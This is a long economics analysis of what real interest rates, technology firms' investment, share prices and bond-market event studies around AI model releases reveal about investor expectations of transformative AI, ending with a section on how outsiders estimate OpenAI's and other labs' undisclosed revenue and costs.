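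Other forces can move yields by as much as a moderate belief in transformative AI would. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, find that the long-run real interest rate, stripped of short-term disturbances, has risen by about one point in the US since 2020. News about government borrowing accounts for roughly a fifth of the rise, while news about AI and the central bank's decisions doesn't explain it. Chow and colleagues reply that the effect of 30% growth would outweigh all others. That is true for the bottom rows of their table, since nothing ordinary adds 13 points to a real yield. But a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add only half a point, which would be hard to detect within a largely unexplained rise of one point. Chow and colleagues attributed an earlier two-point rise in real yields, during 2022, to inflation,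 the war in Ukraine and central banks.

Researchers also disagree about whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. One objection is that some investors might gain far more from AI than others. Chow and colleagues answer that asset prices reflect the views of the wealthy most, so yields would rise if rich people stopped saving. That assumes the people who gain most from AI help set bond prices. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modelled a race to own capital before AI arrives, which pushed one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. Maresca's later paper, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models households that differ in what they own, and finds that the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

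Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". AI might bring new goods, such as treatments that add decades to life, which would give people a reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become, in which case yields needn't rise. Yields also needn't rise if people care only about how much they have compared with others. In both cases, a risk of extinction would still raise yields.

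That second half of the argument has the least evidence. The best evidence comes from individuals. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, so they do invest less in their future. Evidence on whole countries comes mostly from the Cold War, and the two 2023 versions of the argument describe it differently. According to the post, people who feared nuclear war saved less, while the paper mostly reports that they saved more.

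Low real yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not believe both that transformative AI will very probably arrive within about ten years and that it will make nearly everyone rich or kill them. They are much weaker evidence against investors seeing a modest chance of it, or expecting the gains to go to a few people.

### What technology companies' investment implies

Wachter and Wachter infer expectations from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together made $155 billion of capital investments in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Their forecasts for 2026 came to about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. If managers invest only where they expect at least to break even, they must believe that AI has become much more productive. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much:

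1. AI equipment wears out at about 25% a year. The $155 billion spent in 2022 would just have replaced what wore out if the companies owned $155 billion/0.25, or $620 billion, of equipment.
2. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of x, the companies want 620x billion dollars' worth.
3. From 2024 to 2027 they have to replace the old equipment that wears out in the first year, expand to the new level and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total investment is therefore 620 × (1.75x − 0.75).
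4. Actual and forecast investment for the four years is $2,452 billion, which makes x about 2.7.

That boom alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter suppose that two more booms of the same size each have a 50% chance of occurring, one in 2029 and one in 2030. If both occur, the addition is 58 points, though the paper's introduction gives about 40. For later years, they estimate the chance of a boom from share prices. The S&P 500 paid dividends of 1.06% of its price in May 2026. They assume that investors require a real return of about 8%, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year to make up the difference. In their model, this growth corresponds to a 4% chance of another boom each year.

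In the model, these enormous expectations raise the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about how many booms will come cancels most of the effect of faster growth. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by 3 percentage points. If the model is right, a real yield of 2.7% is compatible with great optimism about AI, and low yields are weaker evidence against such optimism than they seem.

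Several of the inputs are assumptions, though. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances because they represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the wide range of outcomes reflects that choice as much as the investment data. The 7% depends on the return that investors are assumed to require. Managers can also be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. And if each of the five companies invests as though it will win most of the market, their combined spending exceeds what any consistent forecast would justify. To address this rivalry, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it alone would survive, and still found factors between 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, but this doesn't rule out that all five are too optimistic.

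### AI shares as insurance

Investors may pay high prices for AI shares even if they don't expect high profits on average. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which Andrews and Farboodi describe briefly, Chen suggests that the shares may insure their owners against becoming poorer because of AI.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI halves an investor's consumption. An AI share will be worth $300 if that happens and $100 if it doesn't, so its average payoff is $120. With γ at 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to the investor if consumption halves. Ignoring any discount for waiting, the share is therefore worth 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 × 2, or $150, to the investor now. That is 25% more than the average payoff, even though the investor may be quite pessimistic about AI. By the same reasoning, a safe bond that pays $100 in both cases is worth $110, so its yield falls.

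Shares that rise with AI use don't work as insurance if AI kills the shareholders or a government seizes the profits. The insurance explanation also fits poorly with the high returns on these shares, since investors should accept lower returns in exchange for protection. However, two years of good surprises could have raised returns enough to hide this effect.

### Predictions for shares and yields

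Rapid growth and extinction should both raise real yields, so yields alone can't show which one investors expect. Combining yields with share prices helps. In 2023 *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* set out a simple table that does this, in which transformative AI brings high interest rates, high prices for AI assets and low prices for whatever AI replaces. The version below covers more beliefs. Each entry gives the likely change if investors came to hold that belief more strongly.

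| Belief | Chip shares | Software shares | Real yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines: AI will soon do most human work, and most people will gain | Up, unless higher interest rates outweigh higher profits | Down where AI can replace the product | Up sharply, unless uncertainty rises a great deal |
| Long timelines: AI won't transform the economy for decades | Down, because customers will need fewer chips | Up, because the threat recedes | Slightly down |
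| Cheap AI for all: many companies sell capable AI at low prices | Up if use grows faster than the compute per task falls, otherwise down | Up for companies that save on costs, down for those that face new rivals | Slightly up, if growth forecasts rise |
| Catastrophe: AI kills everyone | Down | Down | Up |
| Catastrophe that people survive: AI makes most people poorer while its owners profit | Up | Down where AI can replace the product | Down |

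## Government bond yields around model releases

If investors expect transformative AI to make nearly everyone rich or to kill them, news that it will arrive sooner should raise real yields. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around major model releases and found the opposite. Long-term yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. A fall of 10 basis points adds about 1% to the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years. (MIT Sloan's summary of an earlier version says that bond prices fell, but yields fell, so prices rose.)

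People have drawn opposite conclusions from these falls. In September 2025, the blog Marginal Revolution covered an earlier version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by Andrews and Farboodi, and answered the title's question with "No". The July 2026 version covers twice as many release dates and concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because AI news seems to move even assets with no direct connection to AI.

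### How the study works

Andrews and Farboodi use the same 30 releases, from November 2022 to December 2025, as in their test of the S&P 500 and Nvidia. The releases are major updates to the main models of the four labs that most often had a model near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. The yields are Federal Reserve estimates for ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of 1 to 30 years and for inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) with maturities of 2 to 20 years. Each event window covers either 15 or 30 trading days on each side of the release.

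The longer windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800 trading days, so an average day falls into more than two windows. In 2025, with 16 releases, it falls into about four. To separate the effects, Andrews and Farboodi used a regression in which the releases' effects add up:

change in yield on day t = sum of α(j) over all releases whose window contains day t + noise

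Here j is the number of trading days since the release, with negative numbers for days before it. If a day falls three trading days after one release and ten before another, the predicted change is α(3) + α(−10). Adding up the α's from the start of the window gives the typical path of yields around a release. The method fully accounts for the overlap only if every release has the same effect, which is unlikely.

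Two tests check whether chance could have produced the path:

- **The permutation test** replaces the release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and repeats the regression 5,000 times. If random dates rarely produce a movement as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. This assumes that labs' release dates within a year are as good as random, which would be false if one lab's launch made its rivals hurry.
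- **The time-shift test** keeps the real dates, including any clusters, and slides the whole series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes that yields behaved in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of later data, so it leaves out every release after July 7, 2025 and uses only 22 of the 30 dates.

Both tests produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields, so a small p-value is evidence of an effect. Andrews and Farboodi tested seven maturities of Treasury bonds and five of TIPS, and testing twelve makes it more likely that at least one will show a large movement by chance. They corrected for this by comparing the largest movement among the twelve with the largest in each placebo run.

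### Falls after good news

To separate releases that impressed from those that disappointed, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. Forecasters moved the date earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

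| Corrected p-values | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time shift, 15 days each side | Time shift, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 releases, forecast moved sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 releases, forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only one of the four results is significant at the 5% level. Because the researchers tried two windows, the simplest correction doubles the smaller p-value to 0.078, which is above that threshold. The evidence is considerably stronger for the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, where three of the four results are significant. Around the other 13, yields hardly differed from those around random dates.

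The shorter window gives clearer results partly because it contains less unrelated news. Yields also didn't start to fall until 10 to 15 trading days before the release, so the extra days in the longer window add mostly noise. Andrews and Farboodi mention this timing as a reason to focus on the shorter window, but they observed it in the same data, so the short-window p-values are probably somewhat too low.

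A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A better test compares a ranking of the releases by how far the forecast moved with a ranking by how far yields moved. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. With 15 days on each side of a release, the correlation was 0.59 for 20-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for 10-year TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. Yields fell more around releases that brought forecasts further forward. With 30 days on each side, no correlation exceeded 0.26, and the corrected p-value was 0.441.

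The figure of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence, because the test counts Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro as separate observations. The two models came out a day apart, so their 31-day windows share 30 days and show nearly the same changes in yields and forecasts.

### Whether other news moved yields

GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and investors tend to buy government bonds when a bank fails, which lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out each release in turn, then each possible pair and trio. Leaving out any one release made little difference. Without some pairs and trios, the result was no longer statistically significant, but yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward.

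They also checked the Treasury yield results in three other ways. First, they controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. Second, they drew their placebo dates from central bank meetings, technology conferences, government bond auctions, and inflation, employment and retail reports, in case labs time their launches around such events. The falls in yields after good news remained significant at longer maturities in both checks. Third, they split the sample by period.

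The 2025 releases provide the most useful check. They serve as a rough test on new data because an early version of the paper by Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields again fell around the nine 2025 releases that brought forecasts forward, although the estimate is imprecise. The test isn't entirely clean, because the researchers also changed their method and list of labs between versions.

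The timing is harder to explain. Yields began to fall two or three weeks before a typical release, but METR's early access to GPT-4.5 lasted only seven days. Rumours might account for the difference, or it might be something unrelated to AI, such as weaker economic news that happened to arrive in those weeks. Treasury trading volume also wasn't unusual around the releases, though prices can adjust to widely understood news without much trading.

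Measuring yields over shorter windows reduces the influence of other events. PIMCO looked only at the days of 43 releases since January 2023, including DeepSeek's, and measured the real interest rate that bond prices imply for the five years starting five years from now. This rate rose by about 100 basis points over the whole period but fell by a total of about 100 on the release days. If its daily changes have a standard deviation of 6 basis points, the total over 43 ordinary days has a standard deviation of about 39, so a fall of 100 would rarely happen by chance. PIMCO sells bond funds and so has an interest in its article's argument that AI may be good for bonds, but its finding agrees with the academic work.

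These studies show that the result doesn't depend on one team's choice of window, but they aren't independent confirmations because they use overlapping releases and the same bond market.

### Opposite movements for open-weight models

Nearly all of the models in the early study, and all of those in the July 2026 version's main sample, were closed. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), the sample also includes open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. It has 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, of which 23 are open-weight and 24 closed. The regression estimates separate paths for the two kinds, using 15 trading days on each side, and also allows for the general trend in yields. (Andrews and Farboodi later adopted Björkegren's regression method.)

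| Maturity of Treasury bond | Change around closed releases, in basis points (p-value) | Change around open-weight releases, in basis points (p-value) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 (0.07) | −4.5 (0.50) | 5.3 |
| 5 years | −19.8 (below 0.01) | +11.6 (0.13) | 31.4 |
| 10 years | −19.5 (below 0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 |
| 20 years | −17.7 (0.01) | +12.3 (0.07) | 30.0 |
| 30 years | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 |

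The difference is significant at the 1% level for every maturity except one year. When Björkegren pools all the releases, the average effect is close to zero. TIPS yields show the same pattern, but the 30-year gap is only 15 to 18 basis points, so part of the reaction probably reflects inflation expectations.

The evidence that yields fell around closed-model releases is stronger than the evidence that they rose around open-weight releases. None of the increases in the table is significant at the 5% level, and they are indistinguishable from the general trend in some of Björkegren's checks. The p-values are also slightly too small, since the 95% confidence intervals in placebo tests contained the correct value only about 91% or 92% of the time.

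Overlap between release periods may exaggerate the contrast between closed and open-weight models. For example, OpenAI released its closed model o1 on December 5, 2024, and Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.3 the next day. The regression divides almost the same 31 days of yield changes between them, so if it attributes too large a fall to one kind of release, it offsets that with a rise for the other. Simple medians, which don't divide the changes between releases, show a smaller contrast of about −10 basis points for closed models and +10 for open-weight ones.

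Dates are another source of doubt. Björkegren dates xAI's Grok 1.5 to March 28, 2024, while Andrews and Farboodi use May 15, two days after GPT-4o's release.

Björkegren also tested whether another trait common to open-weight models could explain the difference. A model's Arena score, its distance behind the best model, and the nationality of an open-weight model's developer made no consistent difference. Neither did the Metaculus forecasts, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. However, if good news lowers yields for closed models and raises them for open-weight ones, a test that combines the two kinds will find little. Björkegren's separate estimates for the two kinds point slightly that way but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

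Around the release of closed models, 10-year yields fell by 19.5 basis points, of which 12.5 came before the release day. Attributing the whole fall to the models requires assuming that much of the news leaked.

### Lower growth or less danger

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls in yields with the standard theory, in which yields rise with expected growth and with the chance that money will stop mattering. They use a simple model with a representative consumer and the interest rates that TIPS imply for loans starting ten years later. Around releases, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates.

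If lower growth expectations explain the whole fall in yields, and γ, the aversion to uneven consumption, is 2, investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.098/2, or 0.049 percentage points, per release. If a lower chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or wealth so great that nobody needs money) explains it instead, that yearly chance fell by 0.098 percentage points. Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower yields, but in this model it would lower them more for longer-term bonds. The fall was about the same at every maturity, so greater uncertainty seems to explain little of it.

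Over 30 releases, these changes would add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, and both totals are hard to believe. If investors expected growth of 2% a year in 2022, they would now expect only about 0.5%. For the yearly risk to fall by 2.93 points, it must have started at least that high, which implies a chance of nearly 60% over thirty years. The 30-year real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, too low to fit such a belief. News between releases may have pushed investors' beliefs back up, as PIMCO's figures suggest. There is also less to explain in Björkegren's pooled result, where the total effect nearly disappears once open-weight releases are included.

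Comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS gives further evidence against the second explanation. An extreme outcome would make both worthless, so a change in its chance should move both prices by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS at long maturities, so a lower chance of an extreme outcome can't be the only cause. Investors may also have lowered their inflation forecasts.

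### How good news could lower yields

Other economists have proposed ways in which yields could fall because investors expect AI to succeed.

The gains from AI may go to people who don't set bond prices. Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract Marginal Revolution quotes, relies on this mechanism. Suppose shareholders and workers consume equal amounts today. AI makes the shareholders' consumption grow by 11% a year, while the workers, who save in bonds, see theirs fall by 1% a year because their labour becomes less valuable. Total consumption grows by 5%. With impatience of 1% and γ at 1, the simple formula gives an interest rate of 6% for the economy as a whole, but the workers would accept a rate of zero. If they set the price of bonds, the rate falls even though the economy is growing quickly.

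The shareholders would want to borrow at a rate of zero and spend the money immediately, so the explanation only works if something, such as a borrowing limit, stops them. Maresca's results also depend on how the model is set up, since the earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* predicted much higher interest rates. In the 2026 model, yields fall only slightly at every maturity, so it may not explain falls as large as those around closed releases. PIMCO offers a related explanation, in which workers who fear losing their jobs save more. Andrews and Farboodi's finding about uncertainty doesn't rule this out, because it comes from a model with a single consumer, which can't represent an individual's fear of unemployment.

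**The wealthy may save more.** Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes that owners of capital save a larger share of their income as they get richer. In the long run, the real interest rate is then

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If AI makes the owners 50% richer, it falls to 1.6%.

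The timing is a problem for this explanation. In Caballero's January 2026 version, the return that investors require falls slowly at first and then faster. In the July version, the AI boom first pushes the interest rate up, because companies compete for money to invest, and the rate falls only after they have built enough AI capital. Good news could still lower long-term yields if investors expect low rates after the boom. If they expect a rate of 3% for five years and 1% for the following fifteen, the 20-year yield is about 1.5%, but the five-year yield is 3%. Short-term real yields should therefore rise on good news, but Andrews and Farboodi found that they fell the most.

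**Government debt may become safer.** In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that taxes back government bonds, and that tax revenue depends on growth much more than spending does. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the reverse effect. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would make the debt, now worth about $32 trillion, worth $1.3 trillion more, and would lower yields by about 70 basis points. (Elsewhere in the same article they give 101.)

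This theory is attractive because it needs only small changes in belief. Kung, Lustig and Paron found that the 10-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over the three days around 17 releases, and by 9.0 over fifteen days. Using their figure of 70, an extra 0.013 points of yearly growth would explain the larger fall. Thirty such releases would add about 0.4 points, which is an optimistic but not outlandish forecast. PIMCO also estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from the term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. That premium should shrink if the government's finances look more secure.

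However, the estimate depends on budgets after 2055. Kung, Lustig and Paron value the government's expected surpluses over the next thirty years at minus $12.5 trillion, so the debt has value today only because they assume that the budget improves after that. Congress could also use the windfall for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for direct signs of safer debt and found little. The price of insurance against a US government default generally didn't move. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened after good news, but it didn't. Neither test is conclusive, because a government can repay its debts in full with money that inflation has made less valuable, and AI news may also make some companies safer. But inflation can't explain the fall in TIPS yields, because TIPS payments rise with prices.

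Björkegren's result may help choose between these theories. A closed model's owner can keep more of the profits, while many companies can use and modify an open-weight model. If yields fall because wealth goes to a few people, they should fall more around closed-model releases. Open-weight models might even raise yields if many more companies borrow to build their own systems. Safer government debt is a less natural explanation of the difference, since growth raises tax revenue whichever kind of model causes it. The theories about who gains fit best if the rise in yields around open-weight releases is real.

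None of the theories explains why yields didn't rise around the 13 releases after which forecasters pushed back their predicted date for general AI. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases brought some good news. On a separate Metaculus question about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose around three of the 13, fell around one and stayed the same around nine. The average change was +0.5 percentage points, compared with +1.3 for the other 17. Most of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023 and could hardly rise further.

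### What the falls imply about timelines

The link between yields and the Metaculus forecasts suggests that bond investors noticed the same progress as the forecasters, but it doesn't show that they share the forecasters' dates. Under the standard theory, falling yields mean that investors came to see transformative AI as less likely or less beneficial, while in Maresca's model they could mean that investors came to see it as more likely. Until economists know which theory is right, a fall in yields can't show whether investors' timelines got shorter or longer.

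The size of the yield movements is also inconclusive. In Chow and colleagues' model, a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise the 30-year real yield by only about 10 basis points. Safer government debt or more saving by the wealthy could offset an effect that small. Yields could therefore fall after a release that made investors think transformative AI was slightly more likely, but they would not fall after a release that convinced investors it would arrive within a few years and enrich nearly everyone.

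Real yields fell most at short maturities around the releases that brought forecasts forward, which suggests that investors had nearer events in mind. If a release changed only what they expected for the 2040s, the two-year real yield should hardly have moved. Investors may have expected AI to weaken employment or lower inflation soon, which would lead the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. They may also have been reacting to ordinary economic news unrelated to AI.

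Even if AI caused the whole bond-market reaction, it could reflect expectations far less dramatic than growth of 30% a year. Andrews and Farboodi's definition of transformative AI doesn't require growth that fast. A belief that AI will add half a percentage point to growth, or shift income from workers to shareholders, could move bond prices as much as a small chance of explosive growth.

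## What AI companies do not disclose, and how outsiders estimate it

Investors who traded on the announcements described so far knew little about the labs' finances. A better model makes a lab more valuable only if customers will pay more for it than it costs to build and run. OpenAI publishes neither amount, so outsiders have to estimate both. In late 2026, two widely used figures, OpenAI's revenue and the compute behind Anthropic's models, needed large corrections.

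### What an investor would need to know

Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 of that on inference, the computing needed to run the model. It then launches a model that costs half as much to run. If the lab keeps its price, its profit per million tokens rises from $4 to $7. If rivals force the price down to $5, the profit falls to $2. Outsiders can look up the new price on launch day, but they can't work out the profit without knowing the running cost.

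The lab also has to pay for training before it sells anything. If training costs $1 billion and each million tokens leaves $4 after inference costs, the lab has to sell 250 trillion tokens to recover the training cost, perhaps in the few months before a better model replaces this one. Many labs have signed compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or rent computing capacity in future years. A lab that owes $20 billion a year for capacity must pay however much it sells, so a rival's launch can hurt it more than it would hurt a lab that rents by the hour.

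| Company | Revenue from AI | Cost of training and inference | Compute owned and promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Selected figures, no public accounts | None | Headline size of some contracts |
| Alphabet (Google) | Audited cloud revenue, but no total for its Gemini models | Mixed with other costs | Capital spending and future leases |
| Microsoft | Audited cloud revenue and an occasional AI figure | Mixed with other costs | Capital spending and future leases |
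| Meta | Audited, but almost all from advertising | GPU-hours for some open-weight models | Capital spending and future leases |
| xAI | Within the accounts of SpaceX, its owner | Within SpaceX's accounts | Within SpaceX's accounts |
| Zhipu AI, MiniMax | Audited | Audited | Partly, in their accounts |
| DeepSeek | None | GPU-hours for V3 and one day of inference | Size of the cluster that trained V3 |

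The largest companies publish audited accounts, but their AI business is hard to find in them. Gemini earns money for Google through search advertising, cloud contracts and subscriptions, and Alphabet doesn't report a combined figure. Investors who bought Alphabet shares after the release of Gemini 3 therefore couldn't check their optimism against Gemini's total revenue in the next quarterly report.

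DeepSeek gave a rare account of inference costs in March 2025. Its V3 and R1 models used an average of 1,814 H800 chips over one day, which would cost $87,072 at $2 per chip per hour. If DeepSeek had charged R1's full price for every token, it would have earned $562,027, more than six times as much. DeepSeek called this income theoretical because V3 was cheaper, it charged less at night, and many people used the models for free.

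### OpenAI's unpublished accounts

OpenAI must publish audited accounts before it sells shares to the public. In June 2026 it confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus (S-1), but it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A confidential filing lets the regulator comment on the document before investors see it. The company must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

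According to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing in September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of safety risks. By early December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Outsiders may therefore have to wait months for the company's audited figures.

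The best numbers come from documents that OpenAI shows its investors and that reporters then obtain. The figures below are from a Wall Street Journal report, as cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Second-quarter revenue is calculated by dividing the loss by the loss per dollar of revenue.

| OpenAI in 2026 | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
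| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss excludes the shares that OpenAI gives its staff, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including them brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the figure that the Financial Times reported, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). The two newspapers' reports are consistent, but the loss in one headline is 24% larger because it includes the shares.

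The Information reported that OpenAI could burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in the first year and $105 billion in the second. OpenAI was trying to raise money when it made these projections, and it had some difficulty. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion by early November. Even the lower valuation was 47% above the $852 billion that investors had accepted in March. Funding rounds put a price on a private lab, but only every few months, which is not often enough for an event study of a model launch.

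### One month's sales multiplied by twelve

Labs usually announce run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue, often from a single month, up to a full year. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* notes that critics find the measure imprecise or even misleading. At a fast-growing company, it can differ greatly from what the company has earned.

Suppose a lab's revenue is $1 billion in January and grows 20% a month. In December it is $7.4 billion, so the lab can multiply that by twelve and announce a run-rate of $89 billion, though its revenue for the whole year was only $39.6 billion. The run-rate is a reasonable forecast for the next year if growth stops in December, too low if growth continues, and too high if customers leave. One unusual month can also distort it. If $1 billion of December's revenue came from a customer who won't return, the run-rate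 is $12 billion too high.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's run-rate against its quarterly revenue. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its run-rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, after growing 77% in the quarter. That implies about $28 billion at the end of June, or $2.35 billion a month. With steady growth of 21% a month, revenue would be $2.8 billion in July, $3.4 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September, or about $10.5 billion in total. The reported revenue was $10 billion, so the run-rate looks plausible. But four times the quarter's revenue is $40 billion, a fifth less than the run-rate.

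OpenAI's projection of $35 billion in revenue for 2026 is harder to reconcile with fast growth. The second and third quarters brought in $16.7 billion, which leaves $18.3 billion for the first and fourth. If monthly revenue stayed at its September level, the fourth quarter would bring in $12.5 billion, leaving $5.8 billion for the first. Unless the first quarter brought in much less than that, OpenAI was expecting hardly any growth after September. The projection may have been cautious or out of date. To reach $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have to average $8.75 billion a month, about twice its September revenue.

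### The $20 billion accounting gap

Labs sell some of their AI through cloud companies, which keep part of what the customer pays. A lab can record such a sale gross, counting the customer's whole payment as revenue, or net, counting only its own share. In the hypothetical example below, a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and inference costs the lab $40.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
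| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's cut | $20 | already deducted |
| Inference | $40 | $40 |
| Profit | $40 | $40 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

When a cloud company sells an AI lab's service, US accounting rules allow the lab to record either the full customer payment (gross) or only its own share (net) as revenue. The choice depends mainly on whether the lab or the cloud company controls the service before the customer receives it. The lab makes the same profit either way. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic books cloud sales gross, while OpenAI books only its share of certain partner sales.

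In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's revenue run-rate was about $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that the company had told investors the figure was nearly $50 billion. Mills's sources say the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two labs. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, investors would have paid 20 times the higher, gross figure or 28 times the lower, net one.

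Even with both totals, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI sells directly. The $20 billion difference between them is what its partners keep. If the partners keep 80% of each sale, they sell $25 billion a year and OpenAI's direct sales are $45 billion. If they keep half, they sell $40 billion and its direct sales are $30 billion. In the second case, OpenAI would depend on its partners far more, and a rival model on the same cloud platforms would be a greater threat.

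Shares in companies that supply AI computing fell after the report. Wheatley lists losses of 8% for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 5.5% for Oracle and 2.9% for Nvidia, on a day when the S&P 500 fell 0.5%. Assuming Nvidia's shares typically move twice as much as the market, their abnormal return was −1.9%, which is within their ordinary daily noise. The larger losses at Oracle and CoreWeave are easier to explain, because both companies rely on OpenAI to pay its bills, and it can't pay them with money that its partners keep. The report was news to investors who had read the $70 billion as OpenAI's own income, even though OpenAI's business hadn't changed.

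### Clues from usage, chip sales and other companies' filings

Data on how much people use AI arrive quickly, but estimating revenue from them takes several guesses. The model marketplace OpenRouter handled about 58 trillion tokens a week in July 2026. If that was 2% of the world's use, as Borri and colleagues estimate, the total was 2,900 trillion a week. That would be worth $75 billion a year at an average price of $0.50 per million tokens, or $300 billion at $2. Nobody outside the labs knows the average price well, because large customers negotiate discounts and subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they use.

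Chip sales limit how much computing the labs can do. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026. If all of it came from AI systems, Nvidia sold about 2 million chips at $40,000 per chip, or 2.7 million at $30,000. It is harder to tell who uses them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates on its *AI scaling* page that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. An investor who forecasts chip demand from those three labs alone would therefore miss most of the market.

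A lab's figures sometimes appear in another company's filings. Investors learned from SpaceX's prospectus what Anthropic was paying SpaceX for computing, months before Anthropic published its own accounts. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, has to report its share of OpenAI's losses, which reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in July to September 2025. The $3.1 billion implies that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in the quarter if Microsoft's share was 27%, its stake after OpenAI reorganised that October, or about $9.5 billion if it was 32.5%, its earlier stake. Both estimates are probably too low, because the $3.1 billion was an after-tax figure.

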